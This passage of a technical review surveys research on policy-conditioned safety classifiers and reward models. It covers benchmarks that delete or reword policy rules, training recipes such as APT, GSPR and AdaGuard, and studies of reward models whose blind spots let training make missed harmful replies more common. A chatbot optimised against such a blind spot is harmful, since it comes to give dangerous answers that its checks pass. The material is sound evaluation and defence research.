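The first test removed the whole policy. F1 fell below 6% for all three models, from 27% for Qwen3-4B, 55% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning and 57% for DynaGuard, because they defaulted to "safe". This is unsurprising, since a general idea of harm wouldn't cover DynaBench's style rules. The drop means the models' detections depended on having a policy in the prompt, though not necessarily on the right rule in it.

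The second test removed only the rules that a conversation broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three models built for this job, changed its verdict in 36%.

These percentages presumably cover only violations that a model had caught under the full policy, since a verdict can't flip to "safe" otherwise. Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 63% and F1 of 27% imply that it correctly detected violations in only about 7% of the test set, or roughly 37 conversations if the modified set is as large as the original. DynaGuard's percentage is based on about 100 conversations. The gap between the two percentages is probably too wide to be due to chance, but the 64% is imprecise.

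Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on policies weakened an ability that general models keep. Their test can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning because it compares DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B, which is half the size and so can't be its base model. Some of DynaGuard's remaining flags could be correct if a conversation broke a second rule that the dataset's labels missed.

A modified version of DynaBench shuffles the rules in half of its examples and deletes the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe ones. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy was 72% on the original DynaBench and 59% on the modified version. On GuardSet-X, a dataset in which a single rule decides each label, Li and colleagues changed only the order of the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at 77% to 78%.

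### Deleting a category, then permitting it

Jiang and colleagues tested two policy edits on CSRM, their reward model that takes a written policy as input. They used BeaverTails examples that each violate a single category. With a strict policy, CSRM labeled 84.3% of them unsafe. Deleting the violated category from the policy lowered this share by 12.5 percentage points, and replacing it with a rule that permits the content lowered it by 70.8 points.

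CSRM still flagged about 72% of the replies when no rule named their category, and about 14% when the policy explicitly allowed them. The edits changed the rate in other categories by only 0.02 and 0.04.

The 72% is surprising because Jiang and colleagues had trained CSRM to do the opposite. Whenever they changed the policy so that a training example no longer violated any of its categories, they relabeled the example "safe". But CSRM also trained on about 330,000 BeaverTails examples, many of them labeled unsafe, and it seems to have kept much of what it learned from them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a remaining bias toward common safety norms.

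Deleting a rule reversed only about 15% of CSRM's flags, compared with 36% to 82% in the LPG test. The content probably explains much of the difference. The BeaverTails replies in the CSRM test involve violence, hate or theft, while many of the DynaBench violations in the LPG test look harmless without the rule. BeaverTails categories also overlap, so a flag can still be correct after the tester deletes a rule. For example, a reply that explains how to shoplift might still break the rule on unethical behavior after the tester deletes the one on theft.

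Jiang and colleagues also tested policies that contradict themselves, as might happen when an operator adds a permission and forgets to remove the old ban. The table shows the percentage of replies that CSRM flagged in five of the 13 categories tested. The bottom row pools all 13.

| Category | Replies | Policy forbids | Policy allows | Policy does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crime | 35 | 94 | 3 | 83 |
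| Hate speech | 29 | 79 | 10 | 59 |
| Violence | 166 | 95 | 1 | 32 |
| Unethical behavior | 136 | 92 | 1 | 10 |
| Privacy | 68 | 96 | 0 | 9 |
| All 13 categories (calculated) | 599 | 91 | 2 | 27 |

When the policy expressly permitted the content, 2% of replies were still flagged, compared with 14% in the first test. When the policy both forbade and allowed the content, CSRM usually followed the permission, but not for financial crime. An operator couldn't predict from the policy text which clause CSRM would follow.

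### The same picture under two policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to images. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 265 images and 2,000 test items, and 262 of the images appear under both a policy that blocks them and one that allows them. The 28 policies combine seven risk categories with settings such as a school, a news archive or a lingerie shop.

The violence policy for general social media allows a photo of a toy lightsaber. The school policy bans toy and science-fiction weapons along with real ones, so it blocks the photo. The news archive also blocks the photo because it counts as entertainment.

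To label the images, three vision-language models recorded facts about each one, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a combat sport, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned the facts into a verdict for each policy. Each prompt contains seven policies, one per category, and the correct answer is "block" if any of them blocks the image.

The main measure is the Policy Shift Score (PSS). Song and colleagues group test items that share an image and a risk category, then pair every two items in a group whose correct verdicts differ. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both verdicts right. The PSS is the share of correct pairs, averaged over the groups.

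| Model | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B (guard) | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (guard) | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (guard) | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Blocking everything (calculated) | 67 | 0 |
| Tossing a coin (calculated) | 50 | 25 |

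The last two rows are baselines. Half the test items are unsafe, so a model that blocks every image gets an F1 of 67, higher than all but two of the models in the table, but its PSS is zero. Random guessing gets both halves of a pair right a quarter of the time. The three existing guards score far below that because they mostly give one verdict per image and keep it when the policy changes.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B did much better after training on matched pairs of this kind. The smaller 3B version had a PSS of 79.0 on policies it had trained on, but only 50.5 on policies held out of training. Human judges were right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get both halves of a pair right about 79% of the time, so the 7B model may not be far below human level.

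Extreme policies can reveal whether a guard tends to flag too much or too little. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, labeled one set of images under five policies, from one that permits nearly everything to one that bans pictures of a kiss. Every image counts as safe under the most permissive policy, but QwenGuard-7B, a guard trained on a fixed set of image rules, flagged 84% of them, and the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 53%. Llama Guard flagged none, but it also scored an F1 of zero on three of the other four policies, so it got this result by calling almost everything safe. The permissive policy mentions that other policies may forbid incitement and harassment, which might excuse a few of the flags.

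### Rewording as a control

A changed verdict is good evidence that a guard applied a changed rule only if its verdicts don't also change when the rule stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran this control on general models that judge records of AI agents' tasks. They reworded a safety policy, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept its meaning. They also ran the original prompt three times to see how often verdicts changed with no edit, and subtracted that rate from the rate for the rewrites.

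In a separate test, a lenient policy covering the same risks replaced a strict one. For example, "must not" became "should avoid".

| Judge | Verdicts changed by a more lenient policy | Extra changes from rewording | Extra changes from moving the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
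| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

The third column averages three kinds of rewording, and the last shows only the one that moves the exceptions to the front of the policy. For every judge, the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did, so the results don't support Weng and colleagues' claim that judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model, changed no more verdicts after rewording than when given the identical prompt again.

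An edit that shouldn't matter can change up to 9% of verdicts in smaller models. A small flip rate in a counterfactual test, like CSRM's 15%, is therefore weak evidence that a model responded to the meaning of the edit, unless the test also measures how often irrelevant edits change the verdict.

A judge that changes its verdicts in the right direction can still change too many or too few. In half of Weng and colleagues' main sample, human labels differ between strict and lenient standards. If the 200 cases in the lenient-policy test had the same mix, a judge that agreed with the humans would have changed about half its verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed many more than that, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed many fewer.

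### When no rule covers the case

In the deletion tests, "safe" is the right answer once no rule forbids the content. Li and colleagues relabeled their examples this way, and Llama Guard and CSRM were trained on examples relabeled the same way. This makes sense because an operator who deletes a rule presumably wants the deletion to have an effect. A site for crime novelists, for example, couldn't use a guard that kept blocking descriptions of murder. It also means that a user whose message is blocked can be told which rule it broke.

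However, a policy may lack a rule because its author never thought to include it. A game studio's policy on violence and slurs might not mention bomb-making instructions, for example, but the studio wouldn't want its guard to allow them. The guard can't tell from the policy's text whether someone left a rule out on purpose or by oversight.

The operator can decide how a guard should treat harms the rules don't cover by writing a default, such as "Allow anything these rules don't forbid" or "Send serious harms that no rule covers to a person for review". A tester could then score the guard against that default. The closest evidence on whether models would follow one comes from Weng and colleagues, who rewrote a policy that began with unsafe conduct so that it began with safe conduct. This shifted GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash toward "safe", but the extra changes were modest,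 at 0.5% to 9.7% of verdicts across the four smaller judges. An explicit default might have a larger effect.

Without a default, a guard judges a harm that no rule covers by what it learned in training. It will probably miss a harm that looks innocuous, as many DynaBench violations do, since all three models in the LPG test caught almost nothing without a policy. It may catch a harm that resembles a familiar one, as CSRM did with 72% of the BeaverTails replies. But that figure probably overstates how well CSRM would catch a new harm, because Jiang and colleagues deleted the categories only from the policy text, and CSRM had trained on labeled examples of all of them.

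Better scores on deletion tests would make this problem worse, because a guard that scored perfectly would allow every harm its policy leaves out, however obvious. An operator could also run a guard with a fixed taxonomy and send anything that only this second guard flags to human reviewers. This would add a check without overriding the policy. The second guard would still miss harms unlike those it trained on, as LEG missed more than half of the copyright prompts.

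## Training changes meant to improve transfer to new policies

Ordinary guard training does not require a model to use the policy text. The developer pastes one harm taxonomy into every training prompt and fine-tunes on thousands of labeled messages. Because the policy never changes, a model can fit the data equally well without using it. DynaGuard avoids this by giving each training example its own rules. Most of the recipes below also vary the policy, so the right answer depends on it and a model that ignores it will get some examples wrong.

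### What a fixed policy teaches

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small general models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, on the 24,096 training prompts of AEGIS2.0, with the same 12 categories in every prompt. Llama's F1 for naming the violated category rose from 0.17 to 0.80 on the AEGIS2.0 test set but fell from 0.19 to 0.02 on the eight FinancialRisk categories. Gemma's F1 on the FinancialRisk categories fell from 0.19 to 0.01.

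Those scores are worse than guessing. When the fine-tuned Llama model named a financial category, it was right 2% of the time, compared with about 12% for picking one of eight at random. The most likely explanation is that the model memorized what each code meant in training. S3 means criminal planning in AEGIS2.0 but defamation in FinancialRisk, so a model that answers S3 to a request for help with market manipulation is wrong under the new list.

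The scores on Do-Not-Answer fit this explanation well. The fine-tuned model's F1 was 76 out of 100 for assisting illegal activities, which is also S3 on that list, and 4 or less for each of the other eleven categories.

The safe/unsafe verdicts degraded less. Llama's F1 on FinancialRisk improved from 0.54 to 0.71 because the untrained model had been flagging nearly everything. But recall fell for both models, from 0.98 to 0.55 for Llama and from 0.72 to 0.61 for Gemma.

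### Augmented Policy Training, step by step

Augmented Policy Training (APT) is the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose. It leaves the messages alone and changes the policy that accompanies them.

1. Take the 24,096 AEGIS2.0 prompts, of which 12,206 are unsafe.
2. For each unsafe prompt, make a copy and delete one to five random categories from its policy, always leaving at least one that the prompt violates. The verdict stays "unsafe", but the remaining categories get new numbers. A question about injecting drugs moves from S5 to S3 if two earlier categories disappear.
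3. For each safe prompt, ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change the policy so that the prompt breaks it. Claude rewrote an existing category in 2,964 cases and wrote a new one in 4,788. The label of these copies becomes "unsafe".
4. Claude left 4,138 safe prompts alone because no sensible rule would forbid them. For these, delete random categories and keep the label "safe".
5. Add the 24,096 altered copies to the originals and fine-tune on all 48,192.

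Liu and colleagues call step 3 guideline editing. In one of their examples, a question about whether people may eat any animal counts as unsafe once the policy includes a category on the ethical treatment of animals. About 30% of the invented categories concerned manipulation, roughly 10% deception, and roughly 10% impersonation. The rest included academic dishonesty and labor exploitation.

The policy edits only change labels from safe to unsafe. Adding one rule is enough to make a safe prompt a violation. An unsafe prompt may violate several categories at once, so a language model would have to rewrite all of them correctly to make the prompt acceptable. Liu and colleagues judged this too error-prone to automate.

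### What each change contributed

Liu and colleagues trained the Llama model on several versions of the data and tested each on FinancialRisk.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 only | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| AEGIS2.0, duplicated to APT's size | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| With categories shuffled | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| With category deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
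| With guideline editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| With deletion and editing (APT) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| With all three | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The duplicated set shows that APT doesn't work simply by adding more data. It also gives a rough idea of the noise, since repeating the same examples lowered performance by 4 points. Relative to that noise, shuffling had no measurable effect and deletion alone gave a modest gain.

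The editing-only model had perfect recall and a precision of 0.50, which means that it flagged roughly three quarters of the queries. Liu and colleagues say that it predicted everything as unsafe, but that can't be quite right, because its precision would then equal the unsafe share of the test set, about 38%.

The model trained with editing alone may flag so much because it learned a new shortcut. Every altered policy in its training data comes with the label "unsafe", so it can learn that unfamiliar policy text means a violation, and all of FinancialRisk's policy text is unfamiliar. Category deletion adds 4,138 safe prompts with altered policies, so the shortcut stops working. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why the two ingredients do little separately and a good deal together. Some of the bias probably remains, since 83% of the altered copies in the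 full APT set are unsafe, compared with 51% of the originals.

### A weaker result on the second model

| Model | AEGIS2.0 F1 | Do-Not-Answer recall | FinancialRisk F1 | FinancialRisk category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| APT | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
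| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| APT | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

APT clearly worked for Llama. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with it scored 0.83 on FinancialRisk, compared with 0.65 for Llama-Guard-3-8B and 0.70 for ShieldGemma-9B. The much larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no guard training, scored 0.81 but was better at naming the category (0.50 against 0.39).

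For Gemma, APT recovered most of the F1 lost to ordinary fine-tuning, but its score of 0.80 is still a point below the untouched model's. Judging by precision and recall, it caught about 80 more unsafe financial queries than the untouched model but raised about 130 more false alarms. On Do-Not-Answer, its recall was 0.57, lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, which had already reduced recall. The only gain that holds for both models is in naming the category, which requires reading the list of categories.

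FinancialRisk was also not entirely unseen. Liu and colleagues used 800 other examples from the same dataset for validation during development, and the instructions to Claude for step 3 suggested financial services as one area for new rules. Neither put test items in the training set, but both favor APT in the comparison.

The medical and regulatory test sets give cleaner evidence on this point because neither was used for validation. On the medical set, APT's Llama model had a recall of 0.99, against 0.94 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.95 with no training. On the regulatory set, recall was 0.77 for APT, 0.60 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.90 with no training. Recall overstates the untrained model's performance, so the category scores are a better guide. APT's category score on the regulatory set was 0.23, well above the 0.09 for ordinary fine-tuning but far below Llama-Guard-3-8B's 0.54.

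### Edits that run in both directions

APT training never includes a policy change that makes forbidden content acceptable, because deletion always leaves a violated category in place and editing only adds or widens rules. An operator who deletes the rule on insults, or writes that insults are fine, needs the guard to adjust to such a change. Liu and colleagues didn't run a deletion test, so it is unknown how an APT guard would respond.

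When Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard, they altered policies only in the opposite direction, deleting the categories a message violated so that its label changed from unsafe to safe. This doesn't require a language model to rewrite anything, provided that the category labels are complete. Jiang and colleagues altered policies in both directions when they trained their reward model, CSRM.

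Song and colleagues went furthest in balancing their training data, in PolicyShiftGuard. Each group in their main training set combines one image and one risk category with two policies, one that blocks the image and one that passes it. The set has 1,908 groups, or 3,816 training rows, split evenly between the two labels, so a model that ignores the policy gets half the rows wrong. They also wrote extra policies and rewordings for training so that the model couldn't memorize which policy went with which answer. Their 3B model still did much worse on policies held out of training, so balanced pairs apparently don't teach a model to read every policy equally well.

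### Reinforcement learning over many taxonomies

A developer can also vary the policy by training on many real taxonomies instead of editing one. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined public datasets, including AEGIS, BeaverTails and WildGuard's data, with human resources and education policies from GuardSet-X, giving 19 taxonomies with 167 categories. Each training prompt lists randomly selected categories from one taxonomy, always including the correct one and sometimes adding an "others" option.

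Training has two stages. First the model imitates 1,383 explanations that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after seeing the correct answers. Then reinforcement learning takes over. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and each answer earns

R = F × (0.55·S + 0.45·C),

where S is 1 for a correct verdict, C is 1 for a correct category, and F is 1 for a well-formed answer, 0.5 for one that rambles on after its reasoning, and 0 for a malformed one. An answer with the right verdict and the wrong category earns 0.55. The training signal for each answer is its reward minus the average of the five, so the model moves toward whatever beat its other attempts.

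RSafe, an earlier method, uses reinforcement learning with a fixed list of categories and rewards only the verdict. Li, Zeng and colleagues trained RSafe on their own data, then trained a variant with the same procedure but with their varied category lists. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four test sets outside the training data.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: verdict | Qwen3-8B: category | Qwen2.5-7B: verdict | Qwen2.5-7B: category |
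|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 54.5 |
| RSafe (fixed list) | 91.8 | 18.5 | 91.6 | 25.2 |
| Varied lists, verdict reward only | 93.0 | 72.2 | 92.8 | 74.1 |
| Full GSPR | 93.1 | 79.9 | 92.8 | 79.7 |

With the fixed list, Qwen3-8B's category accuracy fell from 76.5% to 18.5%, roughly the effect AEGIS2.0 had on the models in the APT study. Varying the list prevented almost all of the loss, even though the model received no reward for naming categories. The GSPR prompt also tells the model to output a category from the list, so the variation may not be the only reason accuracy held up.

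Full GSPR, however, improved only slightly on the untrained model. It gained 0.4 points of verdict accuracy and 3.4 points of category accuracy on Qwen3-8B. On OpenAI's moderation set, it did worse than the untrained model on both measures. On Do-Not-Answer, GSPR scored 92.3%, but a guard that never flagged anything would score 91% because 854 of the 939 replies are safe.

The four test sets mostly contain familiar harms in new wording. OpenAI's set covers sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. A second covers sex crimes, self-harm and violent crime, and a third takes its categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Most of Do-Not-Answer's categories have close equivalents in WildGuard's data, which GSPR was trained on. GuardSet-X has eight domains and the researchers trained on two, so they could have held out the other six to test new kinds of policies.

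Reinforcement learning does not by itself make a guard transfer to new policies. Piao and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning under one policy makes image guards overfit it, and that rewarding verdicts under a stated policy preserves more of the model's general ability. Yet in Song and colleagues' benchmark, the guard they trained with reinforcement learning alone was among those that mostly gave an image the same verdict when the policy changed.

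### Counterfactual policies for agents

Feng and colleagues built AdaGuard (September 2026) for policies that an operator writes, with anywhere from 1 to 100 rules. Their dataset, AdaptiveSafety, has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, most of them records of an AI agent's work. They varied the data in three ways:

- **Policy counterfactuals** keep the record and change a permission, condition, threshold or exception.
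- **Behavioral counterfactuals** keep the policy and change what happened, for instance whether the agent had authorization or whether a tool call succeeded.
- **Structural changes** reorder the rules, rename their identifiers or add relevant rules that nobody broke, and the correct answer keeps its meaning.

The third kind addresses the memorized codes directly, because an identifier means only what the current policy says it means.

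The guard has to list every rule the agent broke. After supervised training, Feng and colleagues trained it with SafePO, their own reinforcement learning method, whose reward gives partial credit. An exact list scores 1 and a malformed answer scores −1. An incorrect list scores −0.5 + F_set + 0.25·F_seq, where F_set is the F1 between the two sets of rules and F_seq is a similar score that takes order into account. Long answers also lose up to 0.05. If the agent broke rules 3 and 7, a guard that names only rule 3 scores 0.33, one that names 3, 7 and 9 scores 0.50, and one that names neither 3 nor 7 scores −0.5. SafePO also gives the short list of rules two thirds of the weight in each update, so that a long explanation doesn't dominate the update.

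The table shows the percentage of correct safe/unsafe verdicts. About half of each test set is unsafe.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (AdaGuard's starting point) | 58.9 | 51.9 |
| AdaGuard-8B after supervised training | 88.4 | 74.8 |
| AdaGuard-8B after SafePO | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 76.1 | 83.1 |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each score highest on the benchmark made by their own developers. AdaGuard-8B scores 13 points lower on DynaBench than on its own benchmark, and DynaGuard-8B scores 16 points lower on AdaGuard's benchmark than on DynaBench. GPT-5.2, which was not trained for either benchmark, beats AdaGuard on DynaBench and DynaGuard on AdaGuard's benchmark.

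The AdaptiveSafety test policies come from the same pipeline as the training policies, so they are new examples of a familiar kind. DynaBench is the more interesting test because its rules come from different authors and govern chatbots' conversations. The rise there from near chance to 77% is substantial, but Feng and colleagues say it doesn't establish zero-shot transfer, meaning success on a kind of policy that played no part in training.

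The study also does not show which change to the data mattered, because Feng and colleagues ran no version without the counterfactuals. Supervised training supplied nearly all of the gain. SafePO added 1 to 2 points at 8 billion parameters and slightly lowered accuracy on both benchmarks at 4 billion. Adding policies to training may help mainly with similar policies. In a test of *UniGuard* (2026), adding examples from PolicyGuardBench's training set raised the score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely changed the score on DynaBench.

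The other AdaGuard, from October 2026, separates training and held-out categories more strictly. Kazemi Rad and colleagues set aside 20 categories before they wrote any policies, so no description of those categories could reach the training data. They then trained two small general models and scored each verdict on each held-out policy separately. The Gemma model's F1 rose from 74.8 untrained to 76.5 after supervised training and then 80.1 after reinforcement learning. The Nemotron model's F1 rose from 26.8 to 46.3 and then 64.5.

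The weak starting model gained far more, as Llama had from APT. Gemma-4-26B, a larger general model with no guard training, scored 88.8 when the researchers combined the verdicts on each message, slightly above the Gemma-based AdaGuard's best of 88.2. Kazemi Rad and colleagues note that the same synthetic pipeline produced the training and test policies. The held-out harms are also familiar, so this tests transfer to new wording more than to new rules.

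### Training a classifier for one policy

Mazza and Levi take the opposite approach and give up on transfer. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, train a separate small classifier for each policy, using only a description of the task and a few unlabeled examples. The difficulty is getting reliable labels without paying annotators, and their method works like this:

1. GPT-5-mini lists the dimensions along which cases can vary, with many specific values for each.
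2. The program picks a value and a target label at random, and the model writes a borderline example to match.
3. A second copy of the model, the advocate, argues that the label is right. Two more copies act as judges and may change their minds over two rounds.
4. If both judges accept the label, the example joins the training set. If not, the model rewrites the example using their objections and tries again.

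Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks. Two tasks each use one rule from DynaBench. The first rule covers how a chatbot should handle a user who repeats the same message, and the second forbids revealing employees' GPS coordinates. The third task checks whether a research plan follows its instructions, and the fourth detects health advice. The table gives accuracy on the human-curated test sets, which have 112 to 200 items each.

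| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plan | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no training | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BARRED | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BARRED | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, BARRED | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, no training | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

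Training lifted the 14B model from about chance to 85% or better on every task. The 3B model matched or beat gpt-oss-safeguard on all four. On three of the tasks, the 14B model only roughly equals GPT-5-mini, which generated and checked its training data, although Mazza and Levi say it surpasses frontier models. On the fourth, health advice, the trained models beat GPT-5-mini by 6 to 16 points. Matching GPT-5-mini is still useful because a small classifier is much cheaper to run.

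The debate seems to matter a great deal. In a separate comparison, accuracy on human-curated data was 0.85 with debate, 0.58 with training on the raw examples, and 0.53 when one model criticized and revised its own examples.

BARRED tests each classifier on new examples of the policy it was trained on, so the results don't show whether a classifier would work on another rule, or even on an edited version of its own. Mazza and Levi leave transfer between related tasks to future work. A first test would take little work, because they already have classifiers for two rules from the same benchmark and could run each on the other's test set.

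## Reward models and harms missing from their preference data

A guard that misses a harm lets through harmful replies the chatbot has already written. A reward model that misses the same harm can also make those replies more common, because training makes the chatbot more likely to write high-scoring replies. Suppose a chatbot in training writes eight replies to a question about blood pressure pills. Seven suggest asking a doctor, and one confidently tells the patient to halve the dose. If the safety score treats all eight as harmless, the helpfulness score determines which ranks highest, and that may well be the confident reply. Training could then turn a reply the chatbot gave one time in eight into its usual answer.

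### Training against a judge with a blind spot

Missed harm doesn't always grow in training, however. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tracked it while they trained chatbots against Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a reply helps cause harm. They counted a harmful reply as a confident miss if Jev was at least 93% sure that it was safe. On human-labeled replies from WildGuard's test set, Jev had 30 confident misses among 267 harmful replies, and no confident false alarms. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, compared with about three if the two models' errors were independent, so using it as a second judge would have caught only the other half.

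The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward of 1 − p on harmful prompts, where p is Jev's probability of harm. A separate guard, Qwen3Guard, checked all 76,800 replies in each run without affecting the reward. Between the first 50 training steps and the second half of training, confident misses became rarer in all 11 runs, but the fall was statistically clear in only seven. Harm that Jev could detect mostly fell faster, so Jev missed a growing share of the harm that remained.

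The outcome was worse with a yes/no reward, which was 1 for any reply with p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Confident misses became more common in both runs, which used the Llama model. This may be because a probability reward is still slightly higher at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.06, while the yes/no reward is the same at both.

Qwen3Guard may miss some of the same harms as Jev and so undercount the misses. When people labeled a sample of replies from late in training, they confirmed ten confident misses. Lee and colleagues tried several language models as judges, including frontier models, and none caught more than one of the ten. The experiment concerns missed examples of harms that Jev generally recognizes. A whole category missing from the training data could behave differently, since there might be no similar, penalized replies to pull it down.

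### How an unlisted harm gets a "safe" label

If preference data contains no examples of a harm, the reward model has to extrapolate. Safe RLHF's labeling rules allow a worse outcome, in which a reply whose only harm falls outside their 14 categories enters the training data labeled safe.

For each reply, Dai and colleagues include the term −log σ(s × C) in the cost model's training loss, where C is the cost score and s is +1 for a reply labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. BeaverTails has no category for medical advice given without a warning, so an annotator who follows the list strictly would label the reply about halving the dose harmless. If the cost model correctly scores that reply as harmful, with C = 1, the loss is 1.31. If C = −3, the loss is 0.05. Training therefore pushes the score down, and probably the scores of similar replies too.

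Annotators also rank pairs of replies by harmlessness, and this could partly correct the error. Someone who marks both replies safe can still rank the dosage advice as more harmful, which raises its score relative to the other. But both scores can stay below zero, and the chatbot's later training limits only the average score. A harmful reply scored −3 lowers that average and leaves room under the limit for replies that the cost model does recognize as harmful.

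How often this happened is unknown, because annotators may have stretched a listed category to fit.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that five replies to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safe/unsafe labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels and push the score of a reply labeled safe above zero, which marks it as unsafe. This would help if the reply contained an unlisted harm. They also found that Dai and colleagues' cost model reacts more to words than to meaning. For example, it rated a reply unsafe even though the reply called social engineering dangerous and unethical and told the user not to attempt it. A model that relies on such words would probably also miss a new harm described in plain language.

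Their own cost model learns only from safe/unsafe labels. Any reply that could help someone cause harm or break the law is labeled unsafe, whatever the user's intent. This rule doesn't rely on a list of harms, so it can't miss a harm because it isn't listed, but it leaves more to the labeler's judgment.

The Chinese company DeepSeek also trained a safety reward model on labels alone, but its labels followed set guidelines. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training data was 106,000 prompts with model-written replies marked "safe" or "unsafe". Without rankings, nothing in this data can offset a wrong "safe" label. DeepSeek also chose the reward for each prompt by the dataset it came from, so only replies to prompts from the safety data received a safety score. The helpfulness reward model would have judged a harmful reply to an ordinary question in the general data.

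### Categories that count for less

A reward model can also cover a category of harm but penalize it lightly. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (*Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, 2024) looked for this in 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make chatbots misbehave. Anthropic had published the conversations with harmlessness scores from its preference model (another name for a reward model). The researchers grouped the conversations by topic and compared the average scores of the most successful attacks. The preference model scored information hazards, such as leaks of private data, as less harmful than malicious uses or hateful content.

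The data contained far fewer conversations with information hazards (1,713) than with malicious uses (12,397) or hateful content (9,907). That could explain a lighter penalty, but it also makes the average less precise. The leaks in this data may also have been milder, and the scores alone can't distinguish a biased preference model from less harmful replies. The researchers fitted a second model to the same scores and got the same result on the Do-Not-Answer prompts, but that model would reproduce any bias in the original scores.

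### What existing tests measure

No one appears to have published a leave-one-category-out test on a reward model or a cost model. A thorough test would also train a chatbot against the reward model and measure whether the omitted harm became more common.

The closest result comes from OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on preference data that compared replies only on helpfulness and contained no potentially unsafe requests. On requests that a chatbot should refuse, the model's scores didn't separate perfect refusals from replies with forbidden content.

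The chatbot they trained against it did better than this suggests. In their mid-sized model, reinforcement learning with the helpfulness reward improved safety, which the researchers suspect was a side effect of rewarding politeness. The training prompts also contained no unsafe requests, so there was little opportunity to reward harmful answers. Still, on unsafe prompts from real users, only 69% of the larger model's replies were free of forbidden content, compared with 99.8% for a chatbot whose training included human-labeled safety data. That data changed the prompts and example replies as well as the reward model, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

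Two other studies use held-out material but test the trained chatbot. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) trains chatbots with a cost model and tests them on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. The prompts are new, but the researchers didn't remove any harm category from the cost model's data. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) holds out categories, for example by fine-tuning chatbots on harassment and testing them on chemical and biological harms, but it doesn't use a reward model. Its researchers dropped HarmBench's copyright items because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them, probably because their training lacked good copyright examples. Copyright was also the topic on which the LEG guard failed.

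The usual safety test for reward models is the safety part of RewardBench, a public benchmark. Each item has a prompt and two replies, and the reward model has to score the better reply higher. The table lists the five subsets as *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes them. It also gives the accuracy, in percent, of Skywork-8B, a strong public reward model, and of RAMO, which the same researchers built from Skywork-8B.

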